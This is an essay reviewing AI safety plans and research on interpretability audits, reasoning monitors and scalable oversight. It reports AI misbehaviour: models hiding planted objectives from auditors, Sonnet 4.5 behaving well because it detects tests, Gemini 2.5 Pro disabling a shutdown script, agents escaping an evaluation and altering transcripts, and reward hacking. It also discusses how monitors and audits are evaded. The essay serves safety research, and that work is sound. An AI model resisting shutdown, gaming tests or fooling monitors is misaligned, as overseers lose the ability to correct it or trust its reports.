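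Making AI useful for safety work is a similar problem to scalable oversight, because AI tends to do worse at tasks that are hard to check, as much of safety research is. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest training AI on problems that are hard for it to check but that people can check afterwards. For example, an AI might design a rocket without tests, rediscover an unpublished result, or propose AI strategy using only what people knew in 2005. They admit that this training could also make AI more capable in general, and so speed up takeoff. But they argue that the company will need these abilities for the handoff anyway, and that training them directly might let it stop at a lower level of general capability.

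Interpretability has no category of its own and comes under other science, along with work on honesty, how models generalise and making deals with AIs. This looks like a failed reverse check, because Plan C is fairly close to Amodei's payoff scenario for interpretability, in which a careful leader has months to look inside its model. But the check isn't fair, because Greenblatt and Larsen assume a disappointing research result instead of leaving the result open. They suppose that by the second phase researchers have a method for decoding reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words, but that it gives only slightly useful results and a schemer could probably evade it. Even a modest chance of getting a decoder in time that a schemer couldn't evade would count in interpretability's favour, because so much of the rest of the plan depends on ruling out scheming.

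Buying time is mostly governance work, with AI doing much of the labour. AIs might design technology for verifying international agreements, such as an inspector that examines a data centre and reports only whether it complies. People can test much of this technology by having one team try to cheat and another try to catch it. But AI may not be very useful for several ways of buying time, including surveillance, until well into the second phase. If governance researchers wait for AI to do this work, the lead could be nearly gone by the time the tools arrive.

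### What AI's help is worth

In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that safety research speeds up by less than AI research does:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

At the start of the second phase, AI research runs at 3 times its present speed, so safety research runs at 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times its present speed. When AI can code better than any person, AI research runs at 15 times its present speed and safety research at about 5 times. The AI research speed-up is therefore about 1.6 times the safety speed-up at first and 3 times by the end. Greenblatt puts the average safety speed-up over this period at about 3 times and expects the gap to widen a little afterwards.

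Suppose, with invented dates, that the second phase begins in a year, lasts six months and leads to a three-month pause. Measured in months of research at today's speed, the coming year provides 12, the second phase 6 × 3 = 18, and the pause 3 × 5 = 15. The coming year's work is then 27% of the 45-month total. Without help from AI, it would be 12 months out of 21, or 57%.

The pause is the least certain part. Larsen's 80% range for the AI research speed-up by then is 5 to 100 times, which the same formula converts to a safety research speed-up of 2.6 to 16 times. Three months would then yield between eight months and four years of safety research.

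No measurement supports the 0.6, and it surely differs between tasks. If it were 0.9 for work that is easy to check, AI at the 15-times stage could redo a month of that work in under three days. If it were 0.3 for conceptual work, redoing a month of it would take nearly two weeks. So people who expect this kind of help have a reason to do conceptual work now and leave easily checked experiments until later, unless the later AIs need their results to get started. Test environments for control, for example, may be worth building early, since Greenblatt and Larsen think that building environments and tests could be most of the difficulty.

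Work that raises the exponent may be worth even more. An increase from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies safety research by 15^0.1, or about 1.3, at the 15-times stage. In the example, it turns the 15 months from the pause into 20 and adds almost 4 months to the second phase. The total gain is nearly 9 months, so achieving it would be worth up to three quarters of the field's effort in the coming year. This favours scalable oversight and elicitation, if current work on them carries over to the second phase's AIs.

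### More time, less time, or methods that fail

With a longer lead, the company can pause sooner, at a level of AI that is easier to control, and pause again later. Strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics also makes more sense under Plans A and B than under Plan C, where a vastly superhuman AI will arrive soon after the handoff. Extra years also open up options such as whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human mind on a computer, which would let people keep up with AI without having to trust it. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that a huge effort using powerful AI could produce this in three to five years. That fits within Plan A's ten years, but it looks very hard under Plan B and is almost hopeless under Plan C.

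Under Plan D the safety team can't make the company pause. It may have to wait until AI is more capable than it would like, and then use that AI to do the basic preparation for a handoff in whatever time there is. It needs techniques that work on a low budget, and Redwood gives this as an important reason for its control research. The right work also depends on where the careful people work. According to *Ten people on the inside*, a responsible company that has fallen behind a careless leader should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader can adopt. If several companies are level, employees of a careless one should concentrate on preventing that company from causing a catastrophe, because the careful companies can do the public research.

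The roadmap relies on three ways of learning by trial and error. Control researchers can test whether an AI that is trying to cause harm would get past their measures, researchers can try out remedies for scheming on misaligned models, and ordinary tests of behaviour show whether an AI is ready for the handoff, though these are reliable only if the AI isn't scheming. If the company knows that one of these methods has failed or is too slow, Greenblatt and Larsen would turn to techniques that people have strong reasons to trust in advance. They most favour keeping the AI's reasoning readable, so that it can't scheme without being noticed. A well-understood method of decoding a model's internal reasoning would also qualify, which makes interpretability more valuable as a fallback than its place in the main plan suggests. If a method fails and nobody notices, the company is in trouble, although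 its other defences may still work.

Catching a model scheming would change the plan too. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company reconsider how it uses the model, inform the public and keep records that would convince a suspicious rival or a foreign government. Ideally the company would also keep other AIs from learning that it had caught the model. Training the behaviour away is risky because the AI may only learn to hide it better. They would use the evidence to push for Plan A, but they also prepare for the possibility that governments do nothing and the company keeps using its models despite repeatedly catching them scheming.

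### Preparing for governments to act

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher sort the future by what governments do, rather than by how much time a company has. In "Light-Touch", governments regulate about as little as they do today, which covers most versions of Plans C, D and E. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. This resembles Plan B but is more aggressive. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them. Greenblatt has no separate plan for this, though he relies on sabotage to defend Plan B. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI and eventually use them to stop frontier development together. Plan A is the closest match, but in *AI 2040* development continues slowly under the deal.

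Barnett and Scher consider the risk unacceptable in every scenario except Off Switch and Halt. Even if there is little political will now, they would aim governance research mainly at making a halt possible should enough appear. Greenblatt starts from the political will that people are likely to have. The two approaches can still agree about a particular project. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments become willing to act in time, and that having the tools ready raises their chance of success from 30% to 50%. That moves 2 percentage points of probability to Plan A. If those points come from Plan D, total risk falls by 0.76 percentage points. Technical work would have to cut the risk within Plan D from 45% to 43.3% for the same reduction.

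A halt would also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Supporters favour such an agreement because they think racing is worse, but they acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, putting sensitive information at risk during inspections and opening some routes to authoritarian rule.

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the "problem profile", how hard the technical problem is, from the "competence profile", how well civilisation responds. Competence consists of making progress on safety, judging risk accurately and holding back capabilities when necessary. Greenblatt's plans mostly vary how much capabilities are held back. A company with plenty of will could still misjudge the risk and spend a year of lead time on the wrong work.

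The two profiles also interact. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. To use invented numbers that average to the table's 45% and 20%, say takeover risk under Plan D is 10% if the problem is easy and 80% if it is hard, and under Plan C 2% and 38%. By the success curve, work aimed at the hard version then does 12 times as much good as work aimed at the easy version under Plan C, but less than twice as much under Plan D. Work on the easy version matters more under Plan D because a careless company may fail to apply a solution that already exists, whereas a careful one will probably solve an easy problem without extra help. Someone preparing for Plan D therefore has much more reason than someone preparing for Plan C to work on simple measures that a busy company would accept.

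In an interview about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the present course won't provide it (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). If he is right, the technical agendas lack time more than anything else, and governance looks stronger in the scenarios where those agendas pay off than it would if alignment were very easy or hopeless.

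### Too much detail and too little ambition

Some people distrust plans as specific as these. For the second phase alone, Greenblatt and Larsen make assumptions about what kind of reasoning the AI uses, how well control is working, whether cheating in training is still a problem and what the American government would be willing to do. These assumptions are unlikely to all hold, and *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's plan for the same weakness. The roadmap is less fragile than a plan that needs every assumption to hold, because it includes changes of course for several ways they could fail, but its order of priorities still depends on them.

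Specific plans can also commit people too early. *AI 2040* calls for total transparency in AI research, while many security experts want to keep that research away from thieves. One reader saw good arguments on both sides and therefore preferred policies that governments can later amend. Once a company has published its methods, it can't make them secret again. But working without a detailed plan is also risky. In a discussion of whether Google DeepMind needs a roadmap for misaligned superintelligence, one critic accepted that projects of up to about ten person-years can manage without one. For the largest research programmes, like Apollo, the critic offered odds of at least 10 to 1 that they had plans from the start.

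Planning for low political will could help keep it low. A company that can point to a published plan for a three-month pause may find it easier to refuse a longer one. Planners can also get used to the risk. One safety researcher gave a talk on such a plan and later called the plan objectively unacceptable. A 10–20% chance of takeover had come to feel fairly low because the researcher's own estimate had once been much higher.

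Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also objects to the handoff itself. In his view, a plan that ends in a handoff lets AIs take over the world, supposedly for good reasons. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. If he is right, technical work for Plan C prepares for a handoff that shouldn't happen, and the most helpful work is whatever keeps people from needing one. Greenblatt and Larsen could reply that AI will end up in charge under Plans C and D whether or not anyone decides when. They expect companies to drift into a handoff as people become too slow to follow events, and think a deliberate one would be safer.

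The table gives some idea of how strong the entrenchment effect would have to be. Suppose work on Plan C lowers the risk there from 20% to 18%, which lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. To cancel that, the work would have to shift about 1.3 percentage points of probability from Plan A to Plan D, a quarter of Plan A's chance. One roadmap is unlikely to do that, but a field that talked only about Plans C and D might. Some work helps with both Plan C and Plan A. For example, a well-documented case of a model caught scheming would help a Plan C company fix its next model and give governments a reason to consider Plan A.

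## Experiments that compare interpretability with other methods

Many interpretability researchers hope to catch a scheming model by looking inside it, even when its behaviour shows no sign of scheming. There are few real cases to practise on, so researchers mostly train a flaw into a model, train the model to deny it, and test which tools help an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. To pass the reverse check, tools that look inside the model have to find more for the same effort than simpler methods, such as clever prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

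### What an audit is worth

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that there is no very convincing account of how auditing a finished model leads to success. If the model is fine, the developer could have skipped the audit. If the audit finds that the model is deadly, a careful developer holds it back, but somebody else releases a similar one. The audit then helps only if people were unsure about the danger, the evidence convinces most of them, and the time gained is enough to change the outcome. Shah preferred using interpretability during training to remove deception before the model is finished. A year later he thought he had undersold audits, because rivals may race less if they know a developer checks its models thoroughly.

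If developers use the tools in training, a model penalised whenever a detector shows deception may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Another commenter pointed out that a developer whose model fails an audit can't count on passing by training another with the same methods, because the new model will probably have the same flaw. On that view, an audit mostly helps developers who already know how to fix what it finds.

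A clean scan can also leave much of the risk in place. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of scheming, and a scan catches half of all schemers and never flags an honest model. Out of 100 such models, an average of 87.5 would pass, including 12.5 schemers, so a model that passes still has about a 14% chance of scheming. A developer that found 25% unacceptable would probably find 14% unacceptable too.

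### The 2023 critique, reviewed by its author

The central claim of *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* is that people can usually do better without interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie later reviewed his post, rated how likely each claim was to have been right, and gave this one between 30% and 70%. But he still couldn't name a technique for reverse-engineering a network that beat classical methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

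He withdrew his claim that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach, and instead claimed that auditing without it is "currently much simpler". The first major demonstrations of deception had come from prompting models and watching what they did. He also thought he had been wrong to call interpretability research too dangerous to publish. He was surprised by how well simple detectors caught "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger, but he wanted to know whether the detectors would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He still thought coordination matters more than interpretability, because only coordination could be enough to keep people safe.

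Dmitry Vaintrob answered the critique in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He accepts that a model could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could ever find it, but doubts that ordinary training produces such models. He also accepts that nobody is likely to understand a large model neuron by neuron, but detecting deception may not require this, since deception is a high-level behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active at each word, checking for deception could take little work.

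The objection he takes most seriously is about timelines. He thinks AGI will very likely arrive before people have even messy tools for tracking deception from the inside. He gives none of his hopeful stories more than a 50% chance, and says they don't show that interpretability matters more than politics or ordinary testing. His post is a good defence of doing some interpretability research, but it doesn't supply the premise the reverse check needs.

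### Games with a planted secret

The best-known test is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Four teams examined a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Those three could both look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, so the game can't show how much each kind of access helped. Training data might be less helpful for auditing a schemer that picked up its aims by accident.

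Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying they had one. One gave hints about a word it never said, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one answered questions as though it knew the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model told what kind of secret to look for, had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

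White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, consistently helped the auditor, but black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text, helped more. The most effective technique was to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only in its own role.

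These models are very different from a schemer. To avoid making the white-box tools look too good, the researchers mixed ten times as many unrelated examples into two of the training sets, which were so small that the secret might otherwise have left an unusually obvious trace inside the model. But the winning tools may have had their own advantage, because they work by getting a model out of the role in which it learned to keep its secret. A model that developed its aims by itself might hide them in every role.

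### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more flaws and tools. They planted each of 14 flaws in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The flaws included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They used two ways of planting each flaw and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wasn't told the flaw, but it could chat with the model as much as its budget allowed, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

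| What the agent had besides chat | Looks inside the model? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words the auditor chose, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
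| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. Without it, the three winning techniques did no better than chat alone, so their lead comes largely from this added engineering. White-box tools might gain from similar engineering. The researchers had already filtered the tools' output several times, but three of the tools only showed the model's internal activity on 50 generic prompts. An agent with a particular suspicion needs more specific information.

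How much a white-box tool helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools. On the hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool added more than 2.1 points to chat alone, so black-box tools had no real lead either. If an audit with that detection rate found nothing, a 25% chance of scheming would fall only to about 21%. This group is probably the closest to the payoff scenario, because a schemer would have every reason not to confess.

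Individual cases show how much the tools overlap. With chat alone, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into recognisable features, raised that to 8, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped the agent expose the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but with one of the black-box tools, the agent exposed that model in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

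Sometimes the agent had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor more capable than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the same tool, so the ranking may change.

The benchmark also doesn't report how much a white-box tool adds for an auditor who already has the best black-box one, which is the figure that matters most for marginal value. Suppose the black-box tool finds 58% of flaws and a white-box tool finds 40%. If their successes are independent, the two together find 75%. If the white-box tool finds only flaws that the black-box tool also finds, the total stays at 58%.

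Black-box tools miss some flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served. Knowing what triggered the loyalty didn't help. White-box tools might catch such flaws, but these results don't show that they would.

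A newer white-box tool may be better suited to this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing its training data, which makes the result more relevant to a schemer than the 2025 game was.

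The descriptions can be wrong. A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, quotes the researchers' warning that the first copy could describe structure that isn't there. An auditor who reads that a model suspects it is being tested has to confirm this some other way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies, and the checking takes extra work.

### When a simple probe is enough

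A developer that knows what it wants to detect inside a model can use a method that takes fewer resources. It can collect examples with and without the target, record the model's internal activity on both, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before comparing them with probes. The team expected a classifier built from a few recognisable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but it mostly didn't. The team got similarly poor results when it tried to use autoencoders to make models forget things. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues concluded that autoencoders are a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, but that building a dataset is better when the target is clear. They gave autoencoders a lower priority because they judged that the results didn't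 justify the amount of work going into them across the field.

The method that did best in this comparison also uses the model's internals. The result is therefore evidence against one resource-intensive kind of interpretability, but it does not support the idea that studying behaviour alone is enough.

It is hard to train a probe to detect scheming because developers have few genuine examples, even though they know roughly what they want to find. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly tell themselves to lie, but still miss strategic deception.

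The team now starts each project from a task that stands in for a real safety problem, and tries the simplest method first. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Ngo repeated the objection he had made to Segerie's critique, that nobody can foresee the uses of new science. He added that researchers are less likely to make important discoveries if they only consider plans likely to succeed within ten years.

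The team accepts that some of the field should follow its curiosity. But it expects too many people to do so because researchers enjoy that kind of work, so it thinks the next researcher should probably be more practical. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this compromise combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, compete with easier methods that don't require it, and drop any line of work that teaches them something without improving the score. That complaint is fair if the goal is understanding, but the score is what matters to a developer with a year to decide whether its model is scheming.

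### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, while a flaw that develops by itself could be more spread out. The few comparisons on natural flaws therefore deserve extra weight, even though they are case studies without proper controls.

The strongest result for interpretability comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at detecting tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Lindsey's team found and subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

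This case is closer to the payoff scenario than any of the planted secrets, because the behavioural tests had stopped working and a white-box method partly restored them. More realistic tests might have exposed some of the same behaviour, and a full comparison would have to include the resources they require. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for simple steering, the method that worked here, over more complex techniques. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort that had gone into them.

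By contrast, the DeepMind team needed only Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and a change to its instructions to investigate its behaviour in a shutdown test. The model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when politely asked not to. White-box methods would have taken substantial resources on such a large model, so the researchers first read its reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

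Monitoring written reasoning would also have helped in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Investigators from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the main model's internals, and METR couldn't send the model questions.

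The agents had been trying to tamper with this evidence. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. A monitor that reads internal activity doesn't depend on what the agents leave in the transcript. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, and describes probes trained to detect it in real time. This test is more realistic than most because models often cheat without anyone deliberately training them to. But customers dislike cheating too, so companies have their own reasons to pay for such monitors.

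### Why Anthropic's team moved to nearer goals

Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it down. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could get worse as the technology develops. There are already signs of this. Lindsey names Claude Mythos 5.2 as one of the newer models that can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the reasoning takes little effort and was enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may not be enough for much longer.

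Lindsey gives this as one reason his team changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that read internal activity and investigations into why a model misbehaved. Tools that put internal states into words already feed into monitors that Anthropic runs, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

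While the team was moving away from a complete account, other researchers were arguing that one might be easier to get than people had thought. Interpretability researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. When the model's design was updated with ordinary improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

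If that holds for language models, researchers could study a model directly without training a second network to untangle it. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons in a language model were mostly sparse and easy to describe. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of the argument. It examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

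A large model can take a long time to read even if its parts are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, yet the biggest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. AI agents could do much of the reading, but somebody would then have to check their descriptions.

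For the reverse check, we still need to know whether neurons beat the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

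Interpretability was more promising for studying "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared only to hide the knowledge, and examining neurons helped to show how. A model with hidden knowledge can pass the same test as one from which the knowledge has been removed, so behaviour is misleading here and examining the model's internals can help.

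### The timelines and lead times that suit interpretability

On short timelines, interpretability is still the best bet for only a few jobs. If a developer will face a possibly scheming model in a year, the experiments give an additional researcher little reason to begin a complete account of how the model works, or to build another general auditing tool that competes with black-box prompting. They give a much better reason to work on models that recognise tests or reason without writing anything down, because simpler methods are failing on those models.

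Even this work may need a developer with a lead. If the scenario begins in a year and projects started today finish at times spread evenly between 6 and 18 months from now, half of them will be ready when it begins. A three-month lead raises that to three quarters, and a six-month lead gives them all time to finish. Greenblatt and Larsen assume roughly this lead for Plan C, in which they give interpretability only a small role. The Sonnet 4.5 case suggests a somewhat larger role, since their plan relies on behavioural tests to decide when an AI is ready for the handoff.

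When a company has no lead over its competitors, Shah's objection is hard to answer. A careless company that finds something alarming may release the model anyway. An automatic monitor is more useful there than an audit, because it can stop an action without requiring the leadership to delay a product. But OpenAI had a suitable kind of monitoring available and wasn't using it when it mattered. Getting a company to switch on simple monitoring would then probably reduce risk more than inventing a better probe.

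Ambitious interpretability needs much longer, until 2030 to 2035 on Amodei's forecast. If powerful AI comes after that, and written reasoning is useless as evidence by then, trying to gain a real understanding of neural networks could easily be the best technical work to start now. Cammarata's results make this more plausible than it looked a year ago. The work may also be getting more neglected, which would strengthen the case for it. In 2023 Ngo agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably going into interpretability, but two of the leading teams have since moved towards practical work, leaving fewer people on the long-term problem.

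A researcher who doesn't know whether models' written reasoning will stay readable can compare research options by their expected value. Suppose a year's work on white-box monitors is worth 5 if the reasoning becomes unreadable and 1 if it stays readable, while a year's work on monitoring written reasoning is worth 0.5 if the reasoning becomes unreadable and 3 if it stays readable. Work on white-box monitors then has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks the chance of unreadable reasoning is above about 31%.

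## Experiments on supervising AI whose work people cannot check

A developer can be right that its AI isn't scheming and still be unable to use the AI's research. Scalable oversight is meant to pay off in a scenario where AI systems do most of the safety research and none of them is trying to deceive anyone, but people can't judge the work without help. The main danger in that scenario is slop, work that looks good but isn't, as in the failure Wentworth considers typical. Scalable oversight is the natural candidate for addressing it because it aims to improve the grading that rewards slop in training.

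AI slop takes up people's time even when they suspect it. A commenter on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) found that detecting and fixing a model's mistakes in mathematics seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer can read a paper and rerun its experiments, or ask how its author was trained and how well the author does on problems with known answers. Most people do some of both. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they have less such evidence about an AI, so they depend more on judging its output.

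How hard it is to check an AI's work depends on the kind of research. Some projects have a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. Most empirical research is harder to grade, but people can repeat the experiments and test the predictions, and other sciences have a good record of doing so. Conceptual research includes deciding which threats matter and whether a safety argument holds. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and philosophers who rely on those methods have disagreed for centuries.

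Carlsmith would automate the empirical part of alignment research first, then use it to run many experiments on oversight, which could help with the conceptual part. The AI he has in mind only has to match the best human experts. Its work should therefore be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's, although experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good.

### Debate, critique and weak teachers

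Suppose an AI reports that a new training method halves how often a model lies, from 20 of 200 answers to 10. The figures are accurate but the conclusion is wrong, because the method mostly taught the model to refuse awkward questions. A busy reader would probably accept the report.

In a debate, two equally capable AIs take opposite sides, and a less capable judge, either a person or another AI, decides which is right. For example, one debater might defend the method and the other reply that refusals rose from 4 to 50. The first then has to answer that, and the judge only has to check that number, not spot the problem. If training rewards the debaters for winning, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Supporters hope that the truth is usually easier to defend than a falsehood.

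Critique is a shorter version of debate in which neither model has to defend a claim it considers false. One model does the work, a second says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides.

Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help at all. A weaker model labels 1,000 such reports as sound or unsound, with many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The hope is that the stronger model learns the distinction its teacher was trying to make and doesn't copy the errors. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

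gap recovered = (student with weak labels − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher classifies 60% of reports correctly and a student trained on correct labels classifies 90% correctly, then a student trained on the teacher's labels that gets 75% right has recovered half the gap.

### Does a second voice help?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and the first experiments gave mixed results. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text containing the answer. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found that debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone when nobody had private information. The second result matters more for safety research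 because people overseeing an AI researcher can usually see all the data but lack the ability to evaluate it.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, whether true or false, the share did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

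This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. The debate group also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

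Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for this unevenness. They showed a judge the problem and a stronger model's answer, and compared having the model defend its answer with having a critic comment as well. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. The gains below are in a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

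| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (model / judge) | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
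| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. That test requires an answer key, which conceptual research doesn't have.

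Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges let less slop through. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected almost no additional correct answers.

### Training against a weaker judge

Judging is harder when the verdicts also serve as the training reward, because the model being trained has thousands of chances to find the judge's blind spots. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to measure the results.

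With the judge alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

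The critic also had to be restricted. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but they admit that the limit can stop a critic from explaining its objection properly. That could be a serious drawback in safety research, where a flaw in an argument may take pages to explain.

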